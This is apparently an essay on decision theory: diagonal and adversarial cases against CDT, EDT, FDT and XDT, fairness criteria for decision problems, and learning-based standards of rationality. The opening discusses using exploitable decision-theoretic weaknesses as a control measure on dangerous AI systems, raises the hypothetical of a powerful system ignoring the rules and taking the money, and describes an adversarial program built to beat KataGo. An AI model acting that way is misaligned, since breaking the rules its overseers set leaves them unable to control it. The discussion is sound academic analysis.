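A system that learns from experience might not keep playing. Casper says that training pushes a system towards EDT if it learns only from the results of what it actually did. Such a system would learn that playing always costs $1 and would presumably stop. He thinks that training pushes a system towards CDT if it also learns from what it would have received by acting differently. After each round, this system would learn that the other box contained $3, and it might keep playing to try to get it. So whether anyone could exploit a real system this way may depend on details of its training that the label "CDT" doesn't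 capture.

Casper surveys dilemmas and reasons about them, but doesn't train a system to have any of these weaknesses or test whether an existing one has them. He grants that AI systems need not follow one decision theory consistently, and recommends checking how a system behaves before assuming it has a particular weakness. A system that understood its weakness might overcome it or build a successor without it.

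He also sees limits on using bad bets to control a dangerous system. The bets work only if the system respects the rules of the game, and a powerful one might take the money instead. If it does respect the rules, an ordinary bribe could probably achieve the same thing.

The later Go results make part of Casper's hypothesis more plausible. KataGo had a lasting weakness that hardly affected its ordinary play, and an opponent that searched for it could beat the superhuman program with moves that a human amateur could answer. But KataGo's losses can be explained without decision theory. A direct test of Casper's claim would have to put a capable system in a game like Omega's, with a working predictor, and check whether the system keeps paying.

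### Looking for an opponent that consults a theory

All the real opponents above try to beat a particular player or whoever happens to be playing. The setter in Skalse's problem and Omega in the anti-Newcomb problem instead fill the boxes according to what a named decision theory recommends, then let anyone choose. Real opponents that do this are harder to find.

One possible real case is a Go program trained to beat KataGo. Its training depended on KataGo, but once training ends it plays the same way against anyone. An amateur does better against it than KataGo does, much as a follower of some sillier theory can do better than XDT's follower in the problem built against XDT. KataGo's developer changed the program to defeat this adversary, and researchers then trained a new one against the changed version, just as Skalse's setter can respond to the repaired theory XDT+ with a new problem,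 DP(XDT+).

The comparison is useful but imperfect, because the researchers consulted a particular program, while Skalse's setter consults a theory that many different programs could follow. Wang and colleagues found that their attack also worked on Go programs the adversary had never trained against, so it exploits a weakness those programs share. But this weakness is a mistake in play, and the same adversary could not exploit a program without it. In Skalse's problem, an agent that follows XDT can reason flawlessly and still do worse than one that follows another theory.

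Another candidate is an opponent that predicts people from the behaviour of a group. A commenter under drnickbone's post suggested running Newcomb's problem on undergraduates, with prizes of $10 and $100, and using choices in a pilot study to predict those of later participants. This would be a real experiment with a predictor of limited accuracy. But the experimenter would still be trying to predict each participant's choice, and could do so more accurately by learning more about that participant. Such information wouldn't help Omega in the anti-Newcomb problem, because the player's own choice doesn't affect what Omega puts in the boxes.

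Casper mentions a cruder case in a footnote, a "mind police" scenario in which Omega destroys any agent it judges to be using decision theory X. Real authorities have punished people for their beliefs, so an environment that responds to how someone thinks is plausible. But the mind police examine the person in front of them, and they have a motive if they want fewer people to hold the belief. The setter in Skalse's problem fills the boxes according to XDT's recommendation without checking who is choosing, pays out real money, and gains nothing when XDT's followers lose.

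drnickbone ended *Problematic Problems for TDT* by asking whether agents are more likely to meet Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, where TDT does well, or problems like his own, where it does not. The discussion didn't produce a real example of the second kind. One commenter said that unfair tests in the real world could matter, but that it was unclear whether there were any.

Wei Dai asked a similar question about *Identity and quining in UDT*. Its author had doubted that one of Wei Dai's own problems was realistic, and Wei Dai replied that it modeled a human-built AI meeting an alien AI in space, with each side deciding whether to build up its arms. He then asked what the anti-Newcomb problem was supposed to model. The author answered, "Frankly, I didn't have a specific realistic scenario in mind."

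The author designed the problem as a simple, partly artificial way to show what goes wrong when a UDT agent identifies itself by its source code. The practical concern behind it was that UDT takes one finite input and produces one finite output, while a real AI would have continuous streams of both and would need to take into account a description of its own hardware. A designer could have that concern without expecting anyone to fill boxes by simulating a UDT agent.

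## How to judge whether a diagonal case counts against a theory

In most of the cases described so far, the follower of some theory loses money, but only some of these losses seem to reveal a fault in the theory. Three cases are useful for comparison. In the adversarial offer, a CDT agent pays $1 for a box that the seller has probably left empty because he predicted she would buy it. In Skalse's problem, the setter puts $2,000 in the opaque box only if XDT does not permit taking it, so a follower of XDT gets $1,000 at most. The crudest is a plain reward, in which a predictor gives $1,000,000 to anyone who follows CDT and nothing to anyone else. Hardly anyone would treat the plain reward as evidence for CDT, so a good test should rule it out. The dispute is over whether such a test also rules out the other two.

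### Fairness

A commenter under *Problematic Problems for TDT* summarised a criterion from Yudkowsky's paper on TDT, which says that the outcome of a fair test depends only on what you do and what others predict you will do, not on what you are. The plain reward fails because the money depends on the player's theory, whatever she chooses. The adversarial offer passes because the seller responds only to a prediction of the buyer's choice, not to how she reached it.

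drnickbone designed his problems to pass as well. He required the reward to depend on which boxes the agent picks, and not on how it picks them or what it would do in other problems. For contrast, he described an openly unfair problem called Discrimination, in which Omega puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box unless it detects that the player is a TDT agent. In his Problem 1, Omega never examines the player and fills the box according to what a simulated TDT agent does. Yet in both problems, a TDT agent leaves with less than the $1,001,000 that a CDT agent gets.

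One commenter argued that Problem 1 amounts to Discrimination. In effect, Omega fills both boxes for everyone except TDT agents, for whom the contents depend on their choice and who can't have both prizes. The commenter imagined a theory, TDT-prime, that differs from TDT only in some detail that shouldn't matter, but that keeps Omega from recognising it as a duplicate. A follower of TDT-prime would take both boxes and win. Since the two theories reason in the same way, TDT agents seem to do worse just because Omega recognises them as TDT agents.

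Others replied that Omega doesn't need to recognise anyone, because it fills the boxes in the same way for both players. If TDT-prime's follower can tell that she is not the simulated agent, she is in the same position as Bob, who saw Alice's name in the simulated code. If she can't, she takes one box and gets what a TDT agent gets. So the argument suggests that Yudkowsky's criterion misses something, but doesn't show that Problem 1 breaks it. As another commenter put it, everyone except the TDT agent knows that they are not in the simulation, and the TDT agent lacks this information because of what she is, not because of anything she decides.

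Skalse's problem also meets the criterion, because the setter never checks who is playing. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse adds that the player always has a better option than the one XDT recommends. In the plain reward case, by contrast, a player who doesn't follow CDT can't get the money whatever she chooses.

One repair is to call a problem unfair if the predictor simulates a particular theory instead of the player. The commenter who suggested this also noted that a predictor might run something equivalent to TDT without labeling it as TDT. To apply the rule, we would need to know when two programs follow the same theory, and nobody has a full account of that. We would also need to know what the predictor would have done with other players, because if the player is a TDT agent, a predictor that simulates her and one that simulates TDT may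 run exactly the same program.

Another participant defined unfair problems by their results, as those where "winning as much as possible" differs from "winning the most out of all possible agents". For example, suppose a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem also gets a billion dollars for turning up. A TDT agent can't get the billion, but she should still leave with $1,000,000 rather than $1,000.

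On this definition, the adversarial offer is fair to CDT because nobody can average more than $0 without private randomness, and a CDT agent could have had $0 by declining. Skalse's problem is unfair to XDT, since no recommendation XDT could make would get its followers more than $1,000, while others may get $2,000. The same problem can still be fair to a rival theory, so fairness is a relation between a problem and a theory, which seems right. Even when a problem is unfair to a theory, we can still sensibly criticize the theory if its followers failed to get the best result open to them.

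But the theories disagree about which results an agent could have got. An FDT agent thinks that a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem could have had $1,000,000, while a causal theorist thinks that her box was empty and $1,000 was the most she could get. Schwarz raises a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Yudkowsky and Soares define a fair problem as one where the outcome depends only on the agent's actual and counterfactual behaviour in that problem. Schwarz argues that if "depends" is about what the behaviour is evidence for, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems. If it is about what would have happened had she acted differently, causal theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box she doesn't control. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks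 it is tailored to FDT.

A commenter under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 post defending FDT, similarly called Newcomb's problem unfair because the predictor punishes people for choosing the most useful act. On any of these readings, the plain reward is unfair. But we can't use fairness to settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem without first deciding which theory is right about what depends on what.

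### Whether rivals face the same problem

Comparing two agents' winnings tells us about their theories only if the agents faced the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two decision situations can be equivalent:

- They are physically equivalent if they have the same possible states and the same available acts, the acts have the same consequences, and the outcomes have the same utilities.
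- They are experientially equivalent if the agents make the same observations before choosing.
- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

Physical equivalence usually brings experiential equivalence, which usually brings epistemic equivalence. In Skalse's problem, experiential equivalence does not bring epistemic equivalence. Followers of XDT and YDT see the same boxes and know the same rule, but if each knows which theory she follows, they disagree about how likely the opaque box is to be full if they take it. If XDT's follower takes it, then XDT permits taking it, so the box is empty. YDT's follower learns nothing about XDT from her own act. A defender of XDT can therefore say that the two agents faced different problems and that YDT did not beat XDT at either.

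Skalse notes that this defence also rules out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem. If an EDT agent and a CDT agent each know their own theory, the EDT agent can predict that she will take one box and infer that it is full, while the CDT agent can predict that she will take both and infer that the opaque box is empty. They are in different epistemic states, so by this standard their winnings aren't comparable. The comparison is still possible if neither can predict her own choice, but defenders of FDT usually have in mind agents who understand their own theory. Those defenders can't use this defence to dismiss Skalse's problem and still cite one-boxers' greater winnings as evidence.

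The plain reward fails even the physical test, because the same act brings a CDT agent $1,000,000 and everyone else nothing.

The adversarial offer can be judged without comparing agents. In a large group of CDT buyers, three quarters bought an empty box and would have saved $1 by declining. The other quarter gained $2 that they would have missed. So with the boxes each buyer faced held fixed, the buyers would have been $0.25 better off on average if they had declined. The same test favours CDT in Newcomb's problem, where every two-boxer would have been $1,000 worse off taking only the opaque box. A causal theorist can point out that most buyers would have done better still with the other box. But a buyer can't act on this, because if she switches, the seller has probably predicted the switch.

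Skalse also considers the reply that XDT makes the right decision in his problem even though YDT earns more, just as buying a lottery ticket can be irrational even if the ticket wins. But a ticket buyer doesn't know the winning number, whereas the player in Skalse's problem has enough information to work out what the opaque box contains.

A better version of the reply is that XDT should recommend the transparent box because its followers then get $1,000 instead of nothing. But YDT's follower doesn't seem to make a mistake when she takes the $2,000. The rational choice would then depend on which theory the agent already follows, and Skalse isn't sure how to make sense of that. He suspects it amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

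### How much weight a case deserves

A theory's failure in a case matters less if nobody is likely to face anything like it. In 2026, a dispute about likelihood arose over Newcomb's Revenge, a case Schwarz had published a few years earlier. His *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* asks whether we should all commit ourselves to one-boxing in case we ever meet Newcomb's predictor, and gives Newcomb's Revenge as one reason not to. The player faces the usual two boxes, but a demon has tried to predict what she would do in Newcomb's problem. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicts that she would take both boxes there.

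Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. If they do, people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem leave with $1,000, and people who would take both leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz thinks this case is no more far-fetched or unfair than Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's demon favours people disposed to take one box, just as this demon favours people disposed to take two.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses nearly the same case in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) to attack the claim that FDT agents end up richest. drnickbone's definition of fairness would exclude the case, because the payoff depends on what the player would do in a different problem. But Bentham's Bulldog argues that Newcomb's problem also ties the money to the player's judgement in a decision problem. FDT's defenders could claim only that FDT gets the most of whatever depends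 on one's decision algorithm, but then CDT's defenders could claim that CDT gets the most of whatever one's act causes.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies by proposing four conditions for the standard class of problems:

1. The agent gets to make decisions.
2. Predictors can simulate the agent perfectly.
3. The agent knows everything about the situation in advance, including what simulations it might be in.
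4. Predictors can simulate the agent's acts but have no access to its decision theory.

The plain reward breaks the fourth condition. The post argues that Newcomb's Revenge breaks the third. If an FDT agent knows that the demon will simulate her in Newcomb's problem, she can choose for the simulation and for herself together:

| Simulated agent in Newcomb's problem | Real agent in Newcomb's Revenge | Payoff |
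|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes one box | $0 |
| Takes one box | Takes both boxes | $1,000 |
| Takes both boxes | Takes one box | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 |

Suppose a demon simulates the agent and supplies the million only if the simulated agent takes both boxes. An FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes in the simulation and in reality, and gets $1,001,000. She loses only if the demon deceives the simulated agent into thinking that it faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem. But if deception is allowed, we can also imagine "Newcomb's Apology", in which the predictor supplies the million only if the player would take one box in Newcomb's problem. FDT agents then get $1,001,000 and CDT agents get $1,000. Similarly, if a case simply rewards agents for using CDT, we can construct another that rewards them for using FDT.

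The post then suggests giving each problem a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and using these weights to calculate an overall score for each theory.

| Problem | Weight | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | n | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | r | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | a | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Plain reward for CDT | c | $0 | $1,000,000 |
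| Plain reward for FDT | f | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Subtracting CDT's score from FDT's gives FDT's lead:

```
lead = $999,000 × n + $1,000,000 × (a − r) + $1,000,000 × (f − c)
```

If mirror-image problems have equal weights, the last two terms are zero and FDT comes out ahead as long as Newcomb's problem has any weight. The post compares this to our confidence that torture is wrong. We could imagine hidden beings who enjoy it, but we could just as easily imagine hidden beings who hate it, so we ignore both. Unequal weights can reverse the result. If the plain rewards cancel but Revenge outweighs Apology by more than the weight of Newcomb's problem, CDT comes out ahead.

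Two cases can mirror each other without being equally likely. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that vengeful demons are rare, whereas people face versions of Newcomb's problem all the time, because others judge their character before deciding whether to trust them. That would make Apology more likely than Revenge too, so FDT's lead would be larger than if the two cases cancelled out. Schwarz agreed that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about things like money. But real people also care about each other, their reputations and doing the right thing, and these motives can give a causal theorist reason to be trustworthy.

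Another participant in the 2026 debate treated some predictors as players with interests, which suggests a way to estimate the weights. Suppose an extortionist can encrypt a company's files, but if the company refuses to pay, he has wasted his effort and faces trouble with the police. He will attack only companies he expects to pay, so a company benefits from being known to refuse. In the mirror-image case, he would attack only companies he expected to refuse, and he would soon go out of business.

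The adversarial offer is equally lopsided. The seller makes money by putting nothing in the box he expects the buyer to choose. A seller who instead put $3 in that box and charged $1 for it would lose money on most sales. We therefore have more reason to expect the first seller than the second, and no reason to treat the two cases as canceling each other out.

Skalse's problem has a natural mirror image, which is the same problem built against a rival theory. The setter profits from neither version, so it is hard to see why one would be more common, except that people might build more problems against a popular theory. It seems reasonable to treat the two versions as cancelling out, and to do the same with plain rewards unless we know something about who is offering them. Bentham's Bulldog jokes that in the actual world, FDT's followers lose out because academic philosophers think they are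 silly.

Commenters under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* also questioned the third condition. One asked why the simulated agent should know about Newcomb's Revenge. If it faces Newcomb's problem but knows that the real agent faces Revenge, it can work out that it is the simulation, which makes it useless for predicting the real agent. The author replied that both agents know which simulations might exist, but neither knows whether it is in one.

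The author's next example has unequal stakes. The prizes are $1 and $1,000 in a small Newcomb's problem, and $1 million and $1 billion in a large version of Revenge, where the billion depends on what the agent does in the small problem. An FDT agent who might be facing either will take both boxes in the small problem, because a chance at the billion is worth giving up $1,000. The author concluded that FDT has no answer to Newcomb's problem in isolation, and that we have to specify which problems the agent might face and how much each one matters. This is a large concession, because the weights used to compare the theories' results now also help determine what FDT recommends.

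Another commenter argued that CDT and FDT should agree under the four conditions. If a CDT agent can't tell whether she is the simulation, she has a causal reason to take one box, because a simulated agent's choice to do so causes the predictor to fill the box. That would remove most or all of FDT's advantage in Newcomb's problem. The argument assumes that, if she were the simulation, she would care how much money the real player gets. Bentham's Bulldog denies that she should be uncertain, because we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and she knows that she is.

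The post's more realistic example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A man dying of thirst in the desert has no money with him, and a driver will take him to town only if she thinks he will pay her on arrival. According to *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, an FDT agent would pay and so gets the lift, while CDT and EDT agents would not pay and so die. A commenter objected that a human driver reads the passenger's face rather than running his decision procedure, so FDT wouldn't tell him to pay either. Someone else suggested that a human who follows FDT only roughly might be easy enough for another human to predict. Unless something like that is right, FDT has much less of an advantage in everyday life than the post claims.

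### What counts as success

Soares and Levinstein say that FDT agents outperform CDT and EDT agents when predictors are accurate. The strictest version of this standard would require that no agent ever outperform a theory's followers in a fair problem. If Skalse's problem is fair, no theory can meet that standard, so XDT's loss there is a reason to give up the standard rather than XDT.

A more modest aim is to do best over a wide and natural class of problems, but we then have to say which problems belong in the class. In the discussion of drnickbone's post, Wei Dai thought that looking for a theoretical line between fair and unfair problems was less useful than finding out which problems we and our agents will actually face. Because we may learn more about that later, he recommended that we not let a fixed formal theory determine our future decisions, and that we make sure we and our agents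 can keep reasoning about decision theory as we do now.

This advice is sensible, and it makes the adversarial offer more important than Skalse's problem, because a real opponent could profit from making the offer. But it doesn't cover how to judge a theory in the meantime.

We could also ask which theory a designer would build into an agent. Schwarz describes an engineer who wants the agent to score as much utility as possible over its lifetime. This standard takes unfair problems into account. The engineer will not build an FDT agent if somebody will punish it for using FDT, and will build a CDT agent if rewards simply for using CDT are common. The engineer would also avoid CDT in a world full of adversarial sellers, and XDT in a world full of setters like Skalse's. So the designer's choice depends as much on the agent's surroundings as on the theory.

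Schwarz adds that FDT doesn't quite follow the engineer's standard, since it also considers what other followers of FDT would do. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up with a much worse life than a CDT agent. A reader objected that the father must have reasoned the same way about the grandfather, and so on back, which leads to a contradiction. Schwarz replied that the case is possible because he meant the links between generations to be reliable but not perfect.

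If Schwarz were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. Such an agent cooperates in many versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A CDT agent with a vengeful streak would refuse to pay a blackmailer. But changing what the agent wants would not obviously help in the adversarial offer, because the buyer loses money even if money is all she wants.

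Academic decision theorists often question whether doing worse shows that an agent chose irrationally. Schwarz calls it standard lore that being irrational can sometimes be better for you. Suppose someone could ruin you by revealing a secret but will keep quiet for $1. An FDT agent would refuse to pay, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant once the blackmail is under way. CDT agents do far better among people already facing the demand, but FDT agents may do better over their whole lives because they face fewer demands.

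Bentham's Bulldog makes the same distinction between dispositions that are good to have and acts that are rational, and thinks FDT's defenders need an argument for ignoring it. A commenter under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggested the two sides are answering different questions, with CDT's defenders asking which act is most rational in a particular situation and FDT's asking which algorithm is most rational across all situations. Another commenter replied that everyone agrees about which outcomes are better, and that it is strange to prefer an algorithm that leaves you to die in the desert.

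Schwarz would ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. He thinks this is a better test than average success in a population, though he admits he can't prove it. He also thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents on his test.

It is unclear how this test applies to the adversarial offer. Suppose the seller fills a pair of boxes for each of a thousand CDT buyers, expecting half of them to buy box 1 and half to buy box 2, and someone then shuffles the pairs among the buyers. Each buyer now has an even chance of finding $3 in the box she chooses, so she gains $0.50 on average. Without the shuffle, she loses $0.25 on average. The shuffle changes only the correlation between each buyer's choice and the contents of her own pair. If it doesn't matter how the boxes came to be filled, then buying looks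 like a good policy that loses because the seller has rigged the boxes. But the buyer knows about the correlation, and it is why she will probably lose. This seems to be the strongest ground for counting the offer against CDT, although a committed causal theorist can still deny that the buyer should act on the correlation.

### Learning from repeated choices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard that avoids some of this dispute by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives. The agent faces a sequence of decision problems. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees what it gets. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are simple procedures that each recommend an option and promise a certain reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two requirements:

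- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, in these tests, its rewards fall short of its promises by an ever-growing total.

In a simplified adversarial offer, a safe option pays 0.5, while a risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent cannot both know the value of each option and take the better one. If it chooses the safe option, the risky one is worth more, and if it chooses the risky one, the safe one is worth more.

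A learning agent can do well here. The safe option always yields 0.5, so the agent can reject the hypothesis "take the safe option and expect 0.5" only a finite number of times. After that, its estimate is always at least 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate in the long run, its average reward must also be at least 0.5. The risky option yields nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the safe option almost every time.

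Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose that in every problem, the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees at least a certain reward, and can efficiently compute that reward. Then, in the limit, its average reward is at least as high as the average guarantee. In the full adversarial offer, the agent can always keep its dollar, so it can't go on losing money to the seller.

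The simplified offer is also Skalse's problem, with the agent itself in place of XDT and the $1,000 and $2,000 scaled down to 0.5 and 1. The agent learns to take the safe option and meets the standard, even though some other agent could have taken the larger prize. If the setter consults a different theory that permits only the transparent box, the agent can learn to take the $2,000. A plain reward for CDT isn't a problem either, because the agent isn't at fault for missing money it couldn't have got by choosing any of its options.

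A common alternative in learning theory is to minimise regret, meaning the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by taking the best single option every time. The calculation holds each round's payoffs fixed, including the payoff of the option the agent didn't take. The simplified offer shows what can go wrong for an agent without private randomness:

| Policy | Average reward | Average regret |
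|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alternates between safe and risky | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always risky | 0 | 0.5 |

Alternating halves the agent's regret compared with always playing safe, but also halves its reward. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the agent cannot make its average regret vanish here without a source of randomness independent of the problem. They think it is implausible to require rational agents to randomise for this purpose, mainly because minimising regret can mean earning less.

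Causal theorists are unlikely to accept this standard as neutral. It ignores what the other option would have yielded, which is what they think matters, and agents that satisfy it learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and colleagues say that such agents generally choose what EDT recommends.

The guarantee also applies only in the limit, with no deadline for learning, so an agent could lose to the seller a thousand times and still meet the standard. It doesn't cover a buyer who receives the adversarial offer only once.
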